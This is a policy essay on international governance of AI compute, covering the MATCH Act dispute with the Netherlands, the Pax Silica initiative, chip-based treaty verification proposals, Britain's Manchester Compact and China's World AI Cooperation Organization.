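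American legislators want to close the gap with the Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act. The bill would give allies 150 days in the Senate's version and 240 in the House's, with some room for delay, to adopt restrictions comparable to American ones on the sale and servicing of chipmaking machines. If they didn't, the US Commerce Department would have to extend American controls to their equipment.

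The Dutch government rejects the MATCH Act, a US bill on semiconductor export controls. "The Netherlands will not have its policies dictated to it," trade minister Sjoerd Sjoerdsma told parliament in late November, according to Xinhua's *The Netherlands strongly opposes U.S. semiconductor export control bill* (2026). The Dutch would rather license exports case by case and coordinate voluntarily with allies, according to IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026). ASML's finance chief has warned that a full ban on servicing machines in China could cut the company's revenue by 14% to 15%. The bill's supporters are trying to attach it to the annual defence bill, and VietnamPlus' *Châu Âu lo ngại tác động từ dự luật của Mỹ* reported on 5 December that Congress planned a final vote before the holidays.

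Nash's bargaining solution helps explain why a deadline has attracted so much attention. In another invented example, a wider Dutch ban is worth 40 to the United States and leaves the Netherlands 10 worse off. If failing to agree leaves things as they are, the two countries split the net gain of 30 equally, so the United States has to give the Netherlands 25 in money or favours to get the ban.

Now suppose Washington can act alone. This works less well, so it is worth only 25 to the United States, and it costs the Netherlands 20. Agreement is still better for both, by 25 in total. The two sides split this gain equally, which leaves the Dutch 7.5 worse off than they are today and reduces the American payment from 25 to 2.5. The United States still needs Dutch cooperation, but the Dutch would sell it for almost nothing because refusing would leave them even worse off.

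All this depends on whether the threat would work. Amuse on X points out that Washington cannot cancel a Dutch licence, although ASML's need for American components, software and customers gives Washington plenty of other ways to apply pressure. IO+ expects China's output of usable chips to fall within 12 to 18 months if ASML stopped servicing its machines there. But the threat might also backfire, because a lithography specialist quoted in the Hindustan Times thinks the abandoned machines would probably pass to a Chinese firm, which could hire ASML's local staff and take the machines apart to learn how they work.

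The Dutch are working on their own fallback. In early December the Dutch prime minister, Rob Jetten, and President Macron of France announced joint projects by eight European companies. Hürriyet Daily News' *8 firms back projects to help EU compete in AI race* (2026) reports that ASML and the French developer Mistral will build computing capacity in Europe. At the same event the president of the European Commission, Ursula von der Leyen, complained that both the United States and China had restricted access to advanced technology. European capacity won't replace American chips soon, but her complaint is an unusual one for an ally to make about the leader of its own coalition. It suggests that pressure strains the alliance even when it works.

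The dispute supports the claim that the strongest holder must bargain. It gives less support to the claims that the bargain will be between equals or that it will produce something much like an institution.

### Pax Silica

The United States has also tried to bring the holders into a single group. In December 2025 the State Department launched Pax Silica, an initiative to secure AI supply chains, from minerals and energy to chip factories and data centres. InfoLibre's *La Unión Europea se une a la Pax Silica* lists the other founders as Britain, Japan, South Korea, Israel, Singapore and Australia. ABC Color's *La alianza de EE.UU. para suministros de IA frente a China crece* (2026) reports that Jacob Helberg, the US under secretary of state who runs it, wanted something more agile than the G7 or the G20.

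It grew quickly. Mint reports that ten more members, including Germany, the Netherlands and the European Union, joined around the time of a summit in June 2026. *Handshakes and the 'Silicon Curtain'*, an editorial in the Hong Kong newspaper The Standard, reports 26 signatories by November.

The Atlantic Council observes that Washington appears to choose Pax Silica's members for what they can contribute. Japan and South Korea make semiconductors, Australia has minerals, and Qatar and the United Arab Emirates bring energy and capital. Unlike OPEC, whose members all sell oil, Pax Silica brings together suppliers of complementary inputs, which is what one would expect if the holders need an agreement among themselves.

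On 15 November 2026 ten of the members signed a further text, the San Francisco Declaration on the Secure Foundations of Enduring Prosperity. They were the United States, Australia, Britain, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates. They declared a common understanding that two things need protection. One is sensitive technology, including materials, knowledge and means of production, whose theft or transfer to hostile actors "would confer a meaningful military or intelligence advantage". The other is the infrastructure that AI supply chains depend on, such as ports, power supplies and communications networks. The signatories called protecting both "a shared endeavor".

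They also resolved to set up working groups. The State Department proposed five:

- policy frameworks that favour innovation
- the adoption of AI in important sectors
- cooperation on supply chains
- "safe harbors" and supply chain security hubs
- the security and resilience of AI

Officials at the San Francisco meeting discussed what these groups could deliver in six months, according to *Omran Sharaf participates in Pax Silica Founders Retreat in San Francisco* (2026), a report by the Emirati state news agency WAM. The groups themselves were still proposals then.

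None of this appears to be binding. The European Commission has confirmed that the original Pax Silica declaration is a political statement without legal force, according to a Euronews report cited in *EU joining Pax Silica comes at cost of AI independence* (Tao, 2026). The San Francisco text is the same kind of statement and contains no deadlines, penalties or procedure for settling disputes. Mint, drawing on the *Financial Times*, reports that the signatories agreed to build a joint list of critical technologies, but the published declaration offers only its two broad definitions. The Chinese news site 观察者网, in *美国联合9国签署AI供应链安全宣言，欧盟准备跟进* (2026), notes that there is so far no common control list or binding export regime.

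The funding is also uncertain. In March 2026 the State Department announced it intended to put $250 million into a Pax Silica fund, and in August it invited bids for a cargo verification system worth up to $50 million, starting in Panama. In *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026), Bureaucracy Times could not establish how much of the $250 million the government had spent or set aside, or whether anyone had won the Panama contract.

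### Who has not signed

The two tightest chokepoints in the supply chain are TSMC's factories and ASML's machines, and neither Taiwan nor the Netherlands was among the ten signatories.

Taiwan takes part in Pax Silica without having signed its declaration. It attended the June summit, and the State Department praised its advanced manufacturing as crucial to AI, according to TechNews' *台出席矽盛世峰會，美國務院：台灣是 AI 革命要角* (2026). The reason it has not signed is probably diplomatic, since most of the members do not recognise Taiwan as a state. The missing signature may matter little in practice while TSMC follows American export controls anyway. But a pact to protect the supply of AI chips is clearly incomplete without the signature of the place that makes nearly all of them.

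The Netherlands at first stayed out of Pax Silica, despite repeated American invitations. It joined in June 2026, the same week its trade minister was in Washington lobbying against the MATCH Act (Gore-Langton 2026, *Netherlands joins US chip pact while fighting ASML export curbs*). In November Helberg expected the Netherlands, Germany, Sweden and the European Commission to sign the San Francisco Declaration within days. They do not seem to have signed. The Standard still reported ten signatories after the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen later that month, and news reports up to 5 December mention no new ones. One of the four could have signed without publicity, and a delay may have ordinary causes. But some EU governments worry that Washington's proposed rules are too broad and would restrict their own technology policy.

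Olson's reasoning would predict roughly this pattern. A small group with complementary roles agreed on a text within a year, which is fast for diplomacy, but the text required its members to give up almost nothing. The allies are in open dispute over sales of Dutch machines to China, where an agreement would require one member to give up a great deal.

### Protecting supply without sharing it out

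An agreement to allocate compute would settle who gets how many chips, what they pay, or who goes short in a crisis. The International Energy Agency's oil-sharing agreement does the last of these for oil. The San Francisco Declaration has no such provision. Its preamble recognises the importance of "mutually beneficial access to emerging technologies", and the Atlantic Council says that Pax Silica members will get a "concierge" service to help them buy American AI products, but such help does not give them a right to have their orders filled.

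Pax Silica therefore aims to protect supply, but chipmakers and the governments that license their exports still control allocation. A member such as India gains some goodwill in Washington and a seat in the working groups. If the United States cut India's chip quota next year, neither declaration would give India grounds for complaint. Even for its members, Pax Silica doesn't solve the deeper problem that a buyer who fears being cut off builds less.

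The initiative has some value. Its working groups could produce a common control list, and officials who meet regularly can more easily notice when a partner's policy is drifting from the others'. In *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*, Jeffrey Bean of the think tank ORF America lists the usual criticisms, including that the initiative is non-binding, unfocused and centred on the United States, but still thinks it is worth building on. As of December 2026, however, it is better evidence that the holders want to coordinate than that they are willing to give anything up to do so.

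### China's objection

China is outside the group and objects to it. VOA reports that the day after the signing, foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning said that AI should benefit all humanity and that China opposed dividing countries along ideological lines or forming closed, exclusive groupings. In July 2026, China launched its own alternative, the World AI Cooperation Organization, whose members are mostly developing countries.

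American officials reply that Pax Silica isn't aimed at anyone. The declaration does not name China, as a source close to the talks stressed in Korea JoongAng Daily's *Seoul joins U.S.-led AI pact as Washington rallies allies before Trump-Xi talks*. But it is hard to believe that the pact isn't aimed at China, because the signatories promised to act together against "economic coercion" and "non-market policies and practices", phrases Washington habitually uses about China. Several signatories have nonetheless kept open the option of working with China. Within days of signing, Australia agreed to hold a dialogue with China on AI safety, and Singapore's prime minister discussed practical cooperation on AI with Chinese leaders. Kazakhstan belongs to both Pax Silica and the Chinese organisation.

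The argument from complements has the awkward implication that the United States must bargain with China, which is also a holder. The Standard cites International Energy Agency figures showing that China is the leading refiner of 19 of 20 strategic minerals, with an average share of about 70%. Chipmakers need some of those minerals, such as gallium, just as they need Dutch lithography. If the United States has to bargain with the Netherlands because it cannot make chips without ASML, the same reasoning applies to China, at least until somebody builds refineries elsewhere.

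In September the United States and China extended a truce in their tariff war to 10 January 2027. Korea JoongAng Daily expected their leaders' talks in November to centre on a trade of Chinese rare earths for American AI technology. Pax Silica's members hope to make such trades unnecessary by finding other sources of rare earths. Until they do, China will remain one of the parties able to stop the supply chain, even if the other holders reach an agreement without it.

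## The view that control of chips makes an AI treaty enforceable

An agreement that included China would have to work even though the governments involved do not trust each other. A government could promise not to train a dangerous model and then train it in secret. Some writers think control of chips could make such an agreement enforceable. The concentration that lets a few holders dictate terms would also make a treaty practical, because only a few suppliers would have to help enforce it. Inspectors could find the large data centres and count their chips, and the suppliers could refuse to sell more to a state that cheated.

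*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) compares the control of AI chips with the control of nuclear technology. The Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose members coordinate their nuclear exports, oversees goods that each have 6 to 59 manufacturers, while many steps in making an AI chip are done by one to three companies. Only five to ten companies could afford the largest training runs, and by 2030 a single run might draw 5 gigawatts of electricity, which is hard to hide. The chips a treaty would need to cover are less than 1% of all high-end chips, so it could exempt phones and laptops.

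### Four institutions that depend on access to chips

Belfield starts with national regulation. A company planning a very large training run would have to tell its government in advance, and might later need permission. It would also have to protect the model from theft, report its data centres' activity to auditors, and share its safety test results. The rules would apply to runs above 10²⁶ floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual calculations that make up training. A company that refused to comply could not buy the chips for a run that large.

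An International AI Agency (IAIA) would make these national rules consistent. Its model is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, which sets standards, inspects nuclear sites and helps its members use nuclear energy. The IAIA would set standards for frontier AI, check that developers met them, and help members with skills and computing infrastructure. It would promote frontier AI as well as try to make it safe. At first it might only compare companies' promises with what they had published. Remote monitoring and inspections would come later.

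A Secure Chips Agreement would penalize states that stayed outside. Belfield models it on the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which restricts exports of nuclear material to states that do not accept IAEA safeguards. Members of the agreement would refuse to sell large quantities of the most advanced chips to any state that the IAIA had not found compliant. A state that later complied could start buying again, so the agreement would offer even China a way out of the export controls.

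Finally, the United States, its allies and the leading companies would form a partnership to train frontier models on chips they had bought together. The closest precedent is the F-35 fighter, which the United States developed with allies who shared the cost and got different levels of access in return. Chipmakers would sell their best chips to the partnership first, and perhaps eventually only to the partnership.

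| Institution | What members give up | What they get |
|---|---|---|
| National regulation | Companies give up secret training runs and some control over release | Permission to buy advanced chips in bulk |
| International AI Agency | States give up some freedom to set their own rules, and let outsiders check compliance | Assurance about other states, and help with skills and infrastructure |
| Secure Chips Agreement | States give up sales to non-compliant buyers, and track their own chips | The right to import advanced chips |
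| Allied partnership | Allies give money and resources, and companies may give up separate frontier training | Access to the joint models, and early access to the newest chips |

A state would find it hard to keep this reward after leaving the treaty. It could join, buy a large stock of chips and leave, but within about four years they would probably be too old for training frontier models.

The exchange is much better for some members than for others. A Gulf state that wants to build data centres would give up some secrecy and get chips it could not buy elsewhere. The United States already has the chips. It would gain some assurance about what other states were doing, but the only reward in the table that it lacks today is the allies' money.

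The national rules that an international agency would harmonise are also weaker than when Belfield was writing in September 2024. At that time, a US executive order required developers to report very large training runs, but the Trump administration revoked it in January 2025. Lee and Hedlin point out in *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA*, an article of October 2026, that no federal law specifically requires AI companies to report safety incidents or dangerous capabilities to the government. The agency would therefore have few rules to harmonise in the United States, where most of the chips are.

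### A button to stop training

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes using many of the same tools for a different purpose. Its "Compute Pause Button" is a set of rules and devices that would prevent anyone from training a model with more than an agreed amount of compute. Some of the devices would be in the chips, which might stop working at a FLOP limit, need a licence that has to be renewed, or connect at high speed only to a fixed set of other chips. Governments would also track chips and their buyers, and limit exports and production.

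Supporters of this view compare the system to income tax. A tax code sets out what people owe, employers withhold tax before paying wages, and auditors later look for people who have underpaid. Similarly, a treaty would set the limit, chips and sellers would block most breaches in advance, and inspectors would look for the rest.

Inspectors would have an easier job under a limit on the size of training runs than under Belfield's scheme. They would only have to show that a run was too big, whereas the IAIA would have to judge whether a permitted run was safe. But a pause would make chips a poorer reward. A compliant state could use its chips to compete at the frontier under the Secure Chips Agreement, but nobody could do so during a pause, when chips would be useful mainly for running existing models and training smaller ones.

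States would therefore have to join mainly out of fear. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), accept this. They propose an agreement led by the United States and China that would limit the scale of training and some kinds of research while preserving access to present-day AI. The agreement makes sense only for governments that believe a more advanced AI could kill or overpower everyone, including the people who built it.

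### Following one chip through a treaty

Both schemes need rules that somebody can check, perhaps "train nothing above 10²⁶ FLOP" rather than "develop AI safely". In *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, a group of Chinese and Western researchers discuss how to turn broad goals into checkable claims (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026). They describe three complementary ways of checking these claims, based on oversight, proof and infrastructure, and say that the mechanisms "vary in maturity".

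Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, rates 20 hardware mechanisms as deployable now, near-term, in need of research and development, or speculative. The ratings are one engineer's reading of the published literature, so secret work may be further along. They are still a useful guide to what would happen to, say, an Nvidia chip shipped from TSMC's factory to a data centre in another member state.

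**At the factory**, each chip would get a unique number and an entry in an international registry. Belfield thinks a basic registry could run on reports from six companies: Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet (Google's parent), Amazon, Microsoft and Meta. That list now looks too short, since Oracle is among the five largest owners of AI compute and SpaceX has the largest data centre. But adding a few names would not be difficult, and Ansari rates a registry as near-term. Creating a number that nobody can copy or remove is harder. Tiny physical differences that arise in manufacturing could identify each chip, but this needs more research.

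The seller would record who bought each chip, and each later owner would be responsible for it until they recorded passing it on. Customs records can already reveal some suspicious trade routes. To check that a chip had reached its recorded destination, a server could send it a coded message and time the reply. Signals cannot travel faster than light, which covers 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so a reply that arrives within 2 milliseconds must come from within 300 kilometres. A reply from 8,000 kilometres away would take at least 53 milliseconds.

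Ansari cites an estimate that such a location system would need several dozen servers and cost under $1 million over several years. Nvidia's H100 already has a protected area that could respond to the system's queries. Software versions are feasible in the near term, but a version that could withstand a government determined to tamper with the chip still needs research.

At the data centre, inspectors would check that the registered chips were there. This requires no new technology, and they could check a random sample instead of every chip. If 5% of the chips had disappeared, a sample of 60 would include at least one missing chip about 95% of the time, however large the site was. If only 0.5% had disappeared, they would have to check about 600 to have the same chance of finding one.

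Finding an undeclared data centre is harder. Its electricity use and heat can reveal it, but Ansari notes that power readings alone cannot distinguish AI training from other work such as climate modelling, and that nobody has published an error rate for the method. Inspectors' access is also a political problem. Belfield recounts that Soviet objections to on-site inspection delayed arms control for years, and that in the 1990s American drug companies lobbied against inspections under the Biological Weapons Convention to protect their trade secrets.

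**While the chip was running**, its owner would report on its use. The size of a training run is

number of chips × speed of each chip × share of that speed achieved × time

An H100 can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second. If it achieves 40% of that, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP takes about 29,000 H100s working for 100 days. An inspector who knows how many chips a site has can therefore work out the largest run it could have done. A limit on the size of a run also becomes outdated quickly. Colossus 1, the data centre that Anthropic rents, could reach 10²⁶ FLOP in about ten days.

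An upper bound cannot verify an operator's claim that a large site spent the whole year answering customers' questions. Cloud companies already keep records of chip-hours, power and network traffic for billing. In one test, software using similar data recognised AI training with 95% accuracy, but nobody has systematically tested such software against people trying to fool it. A developer could also split up the work. Ansari gives the example of BLOOM, a model whose training took 5.8 × 10²³ FLOP and could in theory have appeared in the records as 58 jobs of 10²² FLOP each.

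A tamper-resistant meter on each chip would provide better evidence. The H100 has counters that record its operations, but Nvidia designed them for finding faults, and someone who controls the chip's internal software can tamper with them. Developers could also save copies of the model during training. An inspector could then rerun a few parts of the training to check whether each leads from one saved copy to the next, but neither method is ready for use in a treaty.

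A partial version may be possible sooner through confidential computing, in which a sealed part of a chip runs a program and certifies what it ran without revealing the data. OpenMined, a non-profit, has piloted an approach with the UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic, and Lawfare argues that companies and oversight bodies could apply it at scale today. That seems right for limited questions about a model. But according to Ansari, current versions do not cover work spread across many AI chips, which is how developers train frontier models.

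After a breach, the other members could stop selling chips to the violator and close its cloud accounts. Both powers already exist. But an embargo does its damage over several years, as the violator's chips age, while a forbidden training run might take 100 days or less.

A remote switch would be quicker. In one design, a chip falls to 1% of its normal performance if nobody renews its licence. Intel already sells processors with features that customers pay to unlock, but a switch that a hostile government could not remove still needs research. Ansari considers the switch's political prospects speculative, because few states would run hospitals and banks on chips that a foreign government could turn off. The signatories could share control of the switch so that none could use it alone, or they could require everyone's approval before a large run began. Nobody has built a prototype of the second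 arrangement.

The measures that would reassure a rival are the least developed, which is a problem for the treaty's supporters. Those that work today are mostly ones a government can use on its own companies. Ansari cites an estimate that on-chip controls would take between 18 months and four years to develop, and another four years to spread widely enough.

*Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), a report from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, is more optimistic. It makes pessimistic assumptions about technology and politics, but still concludes that states could verify many agreements without speculative advances. Checking compliance with rules on data centres appears possible within a few years if governments make a serious effort. The two assessments differ less than they seem to, because states could start with inspectors and equipment fitted to existing sites,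 and wait for better chips before attempting anything that depends on precise metering. How much confidence states would need before signing is a political judgement.

### Chips outside the registry, and runs below the limit

A registry that opened tomorrow would miss every chip already in use, including the smuggled ones. The usual reply is that old chips quickly become a small part of the total. If the stock kept tripling every year, as it did in 2025, unregistered chips would make up a third of it after one year and a ninth after two.

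That reply answers the worry that a cheat will take the lead, because the growing stock of new chips will provide far more computing power than the old ones, but it doesn't help if any model above a certain size is dangerous. The 29,000 H100s in the earlier example are about 0.15% of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025. A treaty meant to stop all such runs would have to find the old chips too, which is why MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of its work on verification starts with locating AI compute. Five American companies own most of the stock and could declare it, which would make the search easier. Finding the rest would require cruder methods. amodo, in *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*, recommends adding intelligence work, whistleblowers and audits to the technical checks.

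Better algorithms pose a more lasting problem, because they reduce the compute needed for a given ability. Suppose the amount halves every year. A model that now takes 29,000 chips for 100 days would, after five years, take about 900 chips over the same period, and an inspector might not notice a site that small. Belfield concedes that the proposals would be much less compelling if large amounts of compute stopped being necessary.

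Al Ramiah and colleagues propose that an expert panel track a broad set of tests, and that the compute limit come down whenever a model reaches a given score with less compute than before. This would keep the rule up to date as methods improved, but each reduction would bring more universities and ordinary businesses under it. At some point the treaty would lose its initial advantage, which was that only a few companies had to be monitored.

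Developers can also get around a limit on training. They can use a large unreleased model to teach a smaller one, or improve a finished model by giving it more compute when it answers. They also may not need a large site. Ansari reports that start-ups have trained models of up to 10 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) on computers spread across continents, and that one such system exchanged data only once every 38 minutes. Those models were far smaller than frontier ones, and it is unclear whether the technique can keep up. If it does, large training runs could become hard to detect within a decade. A limit on compute is therefore best understood as a way to gain time.

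### China's own chips

Chinese chip factories make it harder both to verify a treaty and to give China a reason to join. If China joined, inspectors could count Huawei's chips at SMIC's factories much as they would count Nvidia's at TSMC's. The incentive to join is harder to preserve, because the better China's own chips become, the less it needs the foreign chips that membership would bring, and the less it has to fear from losing them.

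Belfield expected the IAIA to begin with American allies and without China, because of mutual hostility, China's objections to export controls and Western fears of espionage. An agency without China would be easier to set up, and Huawei's output is still small compared with Nvidia's. But it would leave out the country whose behaviour the United States most wants to check. The allies would be verifying one another, and China would have stronger reasons to build a separate supply chain.

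Scher and colleagues put the United States and China at the centre from the start. Their proposal fits the problem better but would be much harder to negotiate. It may also be feasible only for a limited time. Ansari sketches a pessimistic case in which the concentration of chipmaking stops being useful for governance by about 2032, and an optimistic case in which it stays useful until about 2036. These dates are illustrations, not forecasts, but controls that took eight years to develop and spread would arrive in 2034, too late in the pessimistic case.

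### Checking without giving secrets away

A government that let inspectors into its largest data centres might expose its companies' methods or the work of its armed forces. Belfield therefore proposes limiting what inspectors see. They might open only a few randomly chosen racks to check that nobody had tampered with the monitoring equipment.

Cryptography could reduce the exposure further. In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, Dong, a scholar at Tsinghua University in Beijing, writes that modern methods can already prove to an outsider that something happened without giving away a model's weights (the numbers that training produces) or its data. It is encouraging that this argument comes from China, since a treaty would need supporters there. But proofs that reveal nothing at all require too much extra computing to cover a whole frontier training run. One suggested alternative is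 for both sides to examine the records together at a neutral computer centre they trust, though they would first have to agree on who built it.

Each side would also have to trust the monitoring devices. A state holds its own chips and can take them apart. Ansari argues that protection against tampering need not be perfect, because a government laboratory could alter a few chips by hand but not thousands, and inspectors could look for signs of tampering. A weakness deliberately built into the design would be more serious, since every chip would have it. China would have good reason to suspect a lock designed in America. Publishing the design of the security parts would let Chinese engineers inspect it, but they would still have to make sure that the factory had followed it.

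### Why the United States would bind itself

All of these technical problems may be easier than persuading the strongest holder to accept limits. A simple calculation shows what is different about its position. Suppose that a state gains G by breaking the treaty without anyone noticing, loses L if the others catch it, and gets caught with probability p. Breaking the treaty does not pay if

p > G / (G + L)

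An importing state caught violating the treaty would lose its supply of chips. If G is 30 and L is 60, a one-in-three chance of detection is enough to deter it, so fairly crude inspections might be adequate. The United States has much less to lose, because no other state can easily cut it off from chips that American companies design. If G is still 30 but L is only 10, the chance of detection has to be above three in four to deter it. Control of chips makes a treaty enforceable mainly against the states that have to import them.

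The Netherlands and Taiwan could in principle withhold machines and factory capacity from the United States. Belfield considers a rival project in which the allies would combine their chipmaking, talent and energy without the Americans, but doubts that it would be credible, since the East Asian allies depend on the United States for their defence. Reflecting this dependence, the proposed partnership would consult its members, but the US government would probably make the final decisions. That might make the partnership acceptable to the US government, which would hardly be bound by it.

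The United States might still want a treaty if it feared the technology more than losing the lead. G is smaller for a government that thinks its own secret training run could go disastrously wrong. L is larger if a breach would make China abandon caution too, because Americans would suffer from a Chinese accident. On this reasoning, the treaty depends on both sides believing the danger is real, and chips matter because they let each side check that the other is acting on that belief.

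Some American analysts want to prepare for such a treaty without committing to it. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues call for work on verification technology, but also for extending the American lead over China, which they think would allow more time to manage the risks and strengthen the United States in negotiations. The report behind the article, from the Institute for Progress, a think tank, adds that Washington should use its AI dialogue with Beijing to prepare verification measures. Preparing for a treaty and extending the lead partly conflict. A longer lead would let the United States slow down more safely, but it would also make China's participation less urgent for Washington and give China more reason to suspect that the treaty was meant to keep it behind.

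The US government has not gone that far. In September 2026 it agreed with China to hold a dialogue and set up a channel for reporting AI incidents, but Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, notes that neither has any means of enforcement or verification. That month President Trump posted that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president (quoted in Associated Press, *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point*, 2026). The US government's AI testing centre has an annual budget of $10 million to $15 million, depending on the report, compared with roughly $80 million to $90 million for its British counterpart.

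### The Manchester Compact and "Pacing the Frontier"

Of the large governments, Britain's is the keenest on an agreement. On 30 November 2026 Prime Minister Andy Burnham told a parliamentary committee that AI might soon improve itself without human direction, and that countries must agree that humans will always keep control. Britain takes over the presidency of the G20 group of large economies in 2027 and wants its members to sign a "Manchester Compact" at their summit that November.

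10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* lists four guardrails. People should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in. Developers should be open about risks and quick to report incidents. Independent experts should be able to check how developers manage those risks. And the public should be confident that AI does good and stays out of the hands of bad actors. None mentions chips or compute. The third comes closest to verification, but it covers developers' risk management rather than counting or withholding hardware.

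The compact could add such provisions later, since the UK AI Security Institute is due to publish proposed international standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami. The G20 has some of the right members for them, including the United States, China, Japan and South Korea, but Taiwan, where the registry would begin, is not a member.

Employees of leading AI developers added to the pressure on 28 July 2026 by publishing an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) counted 1,134 signatories that day, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. The total later passed 1,300. thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter.

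The signatories argue that any company or country would lose too much by slowing down alone. In a passage quoted in Communicate Online's *AI leaders urge US government to prepare safeguards as automation accelerates*, they ask the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for pacing automated AI development. They do not mention chips in that request either. A chip registry would be one such tool and a way of monitoring research inside companies would be another, but the signatories do not choose between them.

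The letter implies some form of verification. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #78* points out that companies and countries could slow down together only if each could check that the others were doing so. Fortune (2026) reports that some experts have suggested a deal like those on nuclear arms, with verification and limits on both sides. The letter is good evidence that many people who build frontier AI want that option to exist, but they did not ask any government to use it. Their employers, who would have to open their data centres to inspectors, have so far endorsed only the search for tools.

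## The view that countries without compute need a universal body

Pax Silica admits states for what they can contribute, and the treaties that Belfield and others propose would work mainly by threatening importers. Neither gives much of a role to a country that makes no chips and owns hardly any, even though its banks, hospitals and power grid may come to depend on AI that runs on hardware owned by others. Supporters of a universal body think such countries need an institution that every state can join. The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, said in Shanghai in July 2026 that AI "cannot be governed by a handful of countries or companies" (UN News, 2026).

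### Access, a voice and protection

People who make this argument often treat three different demands as one. The first is guaranteed access to a certain amount of computing power at a price the country can afford. The second is a voice when others write the rules, through a vote or at least a formal hearing. The third is protection against being cut off, which would limit when a supplier may stop serving a country, perhaps with a notice period and a neutral panel to hear complaints.

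A country can have access to compute, a voice in how it is governed, or protection against policy changes without having the other two. A Gulf state with an American export licence has access, but it has no vote on licensing policy and no protection if that policy changes. A state with a seat in a UN forum has a voice but may still have no chips.

Recent events support the demand for protection. On 12 June 2026 the US government put export controls on two of Anthropic's models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, according to Financial Express' *What is WAICO?*. Anthropic had to shut out all foreign nationals, including those living in the United States. It could not immediately check users' nationality, so it suspended access more widely. The government lifted the controls after only 18 days, on 30 June, but a foreign hospital that relied on the models would have had nobody to appeal to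 during that time.

The danger of being cut off is greatest for the countries that own the least compute. An embargo on new chips takes years to have a serious effect, but access to rented compute and to models run abroad can end within a day.

The philosopher Philip Pettit has argued that a person with a kind master is still unfree, because the master could turn cruel at any time. If the same is true of states, generous chip licences would not resolve the complaint of countries without compute, since Washington could revoke the licences whenever it liked. This is the best reason to think that a promise of steady supply isn't enough unless it binds the supplier and someone other than the supplier interprets it.

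But the case for protection by treaty depends on how few alternative suppliers there are, and it would weaken if good ones appeared. Most countries import their cars, and nobody proposes a world body to guarantee the supply, because an importer that falls out with one carmaker can go to another. Just Security's *Combatting AI Coercion and the Unexpected Climate Dividend* contrasts most commodities, which have many sellers, with AI, where a handful of companies can withdraw access at will.

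The demand for a voice is based on the harm that AI can do across borders, which a wider choice of suppliers would not prevent. A country exposed to that harm has a claim to be heard about the safeguards, whether or not it wants compute.

### What the World AI Cooperation Organization offers

China has led the largest attempt so far to create such a body. Twenty-nine states, including China, signed the founding agreement of the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai* (Stan, 2026) reports 10 African and 12 Asian founders, alongside Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela. Eight more states, including Iran, Vietnam and Tanzania, signed at the end of July, according to CCTV News' *又有多国签署《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》* (2026). By November, the Chinese foreign ministry counted 38 founding members.

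Any state may apply to join WAICO, so it is universal in form, but the United States, Japan, South Korea, Australia, India and every EU member stayed out (Hárs 2026, *WAICO emerges*). China is the only member that has much compute.

Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law, goes through the agreement article by article. The agreement covers only civilian AI. Its stated purposes are to make AI available to all, widen cooperation, narrow the gap between countries that have AI and those that don't, and deal with the risks. WAICO is supposed to align technical standards, help members build skills, encourage open-source development, and set up a platform that matches supply with demand among its members. The platform comes closest to distributing compute, since a member with idle data centres could perhaps offer time on them to another, but it doesn't oblige any member to offer anything.

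A Council of the member states makes the decisions. It first seeks consensus, and if that fails, it decides by a two-thirds majority of those present and voting. A quorum is two-thirds of the members, so with 38 members, 26 could hold a meeting and 18 of them could pass a decision. This would give small states a real say. Magliveras thinks the Council could even issue legally binding principles without a further treaty. But a rule about chip sales would bind only the members, and members other than China sell hardly any chips.

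WAICO comes into being once three states ratify its founding agreement. Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026) reported that China's legislature voted to ratify on 6 November. China was the first state to ratify, and three days later its foreign ministry still described the organisation as under construction, according to Yicai's *中国率先批准《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》体现真诚意愿和坚定承诺* (2026). WAICO could therefore open with only three members, which Magliveras thinks would defeat its purpose if others were slow to follow.

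Members will pay annual contributions on a scale based on the Universal Postal Union's, which sorts countries into ten classes and has an extra one for the poorest. The Council will set the amounts. It can also accept money from outside governments, companies and individuals, and WAICO may earn income from its projects.

China's own pledges are more concrete. Xi (2026), in *Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping at opening ceremony*, promised developing countries 5,000 places on AI training courses and seminars over five years. China will also set up centres for applying AI with six regional groups, including the African Union and the Arab League, and give 30 countries access to an AI system that warns of dangerous weather. Xi did not offer chips or computing time. The weather system could save lives, but the training is modest. If 130 countries shared the places equally, each would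 get about eight a year.

China has few chips to spare because its own developers want more than they can get, but it can more easily give away models. *China's Action Plan for Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a Xinhua text reprinted by Digital Watch, calls AI "an international public good". That description fits a published model but not the chips that run it.

A published model gives some protection against being cut off. The Chinese company Moonshot AI launched one called Kimi K3 on the same day as Xi's speech. It has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *29 Countries Agree to Establish World AI Cooperation Organization*. At one byte per parameter, it would fill the memory of 35 H100 chips, costing about $1.2 million at $34,000 each. Even a small state could afford that and keep some essential offices running if foreign suppliers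 withdrew, but serving its whole population would take far more chips.

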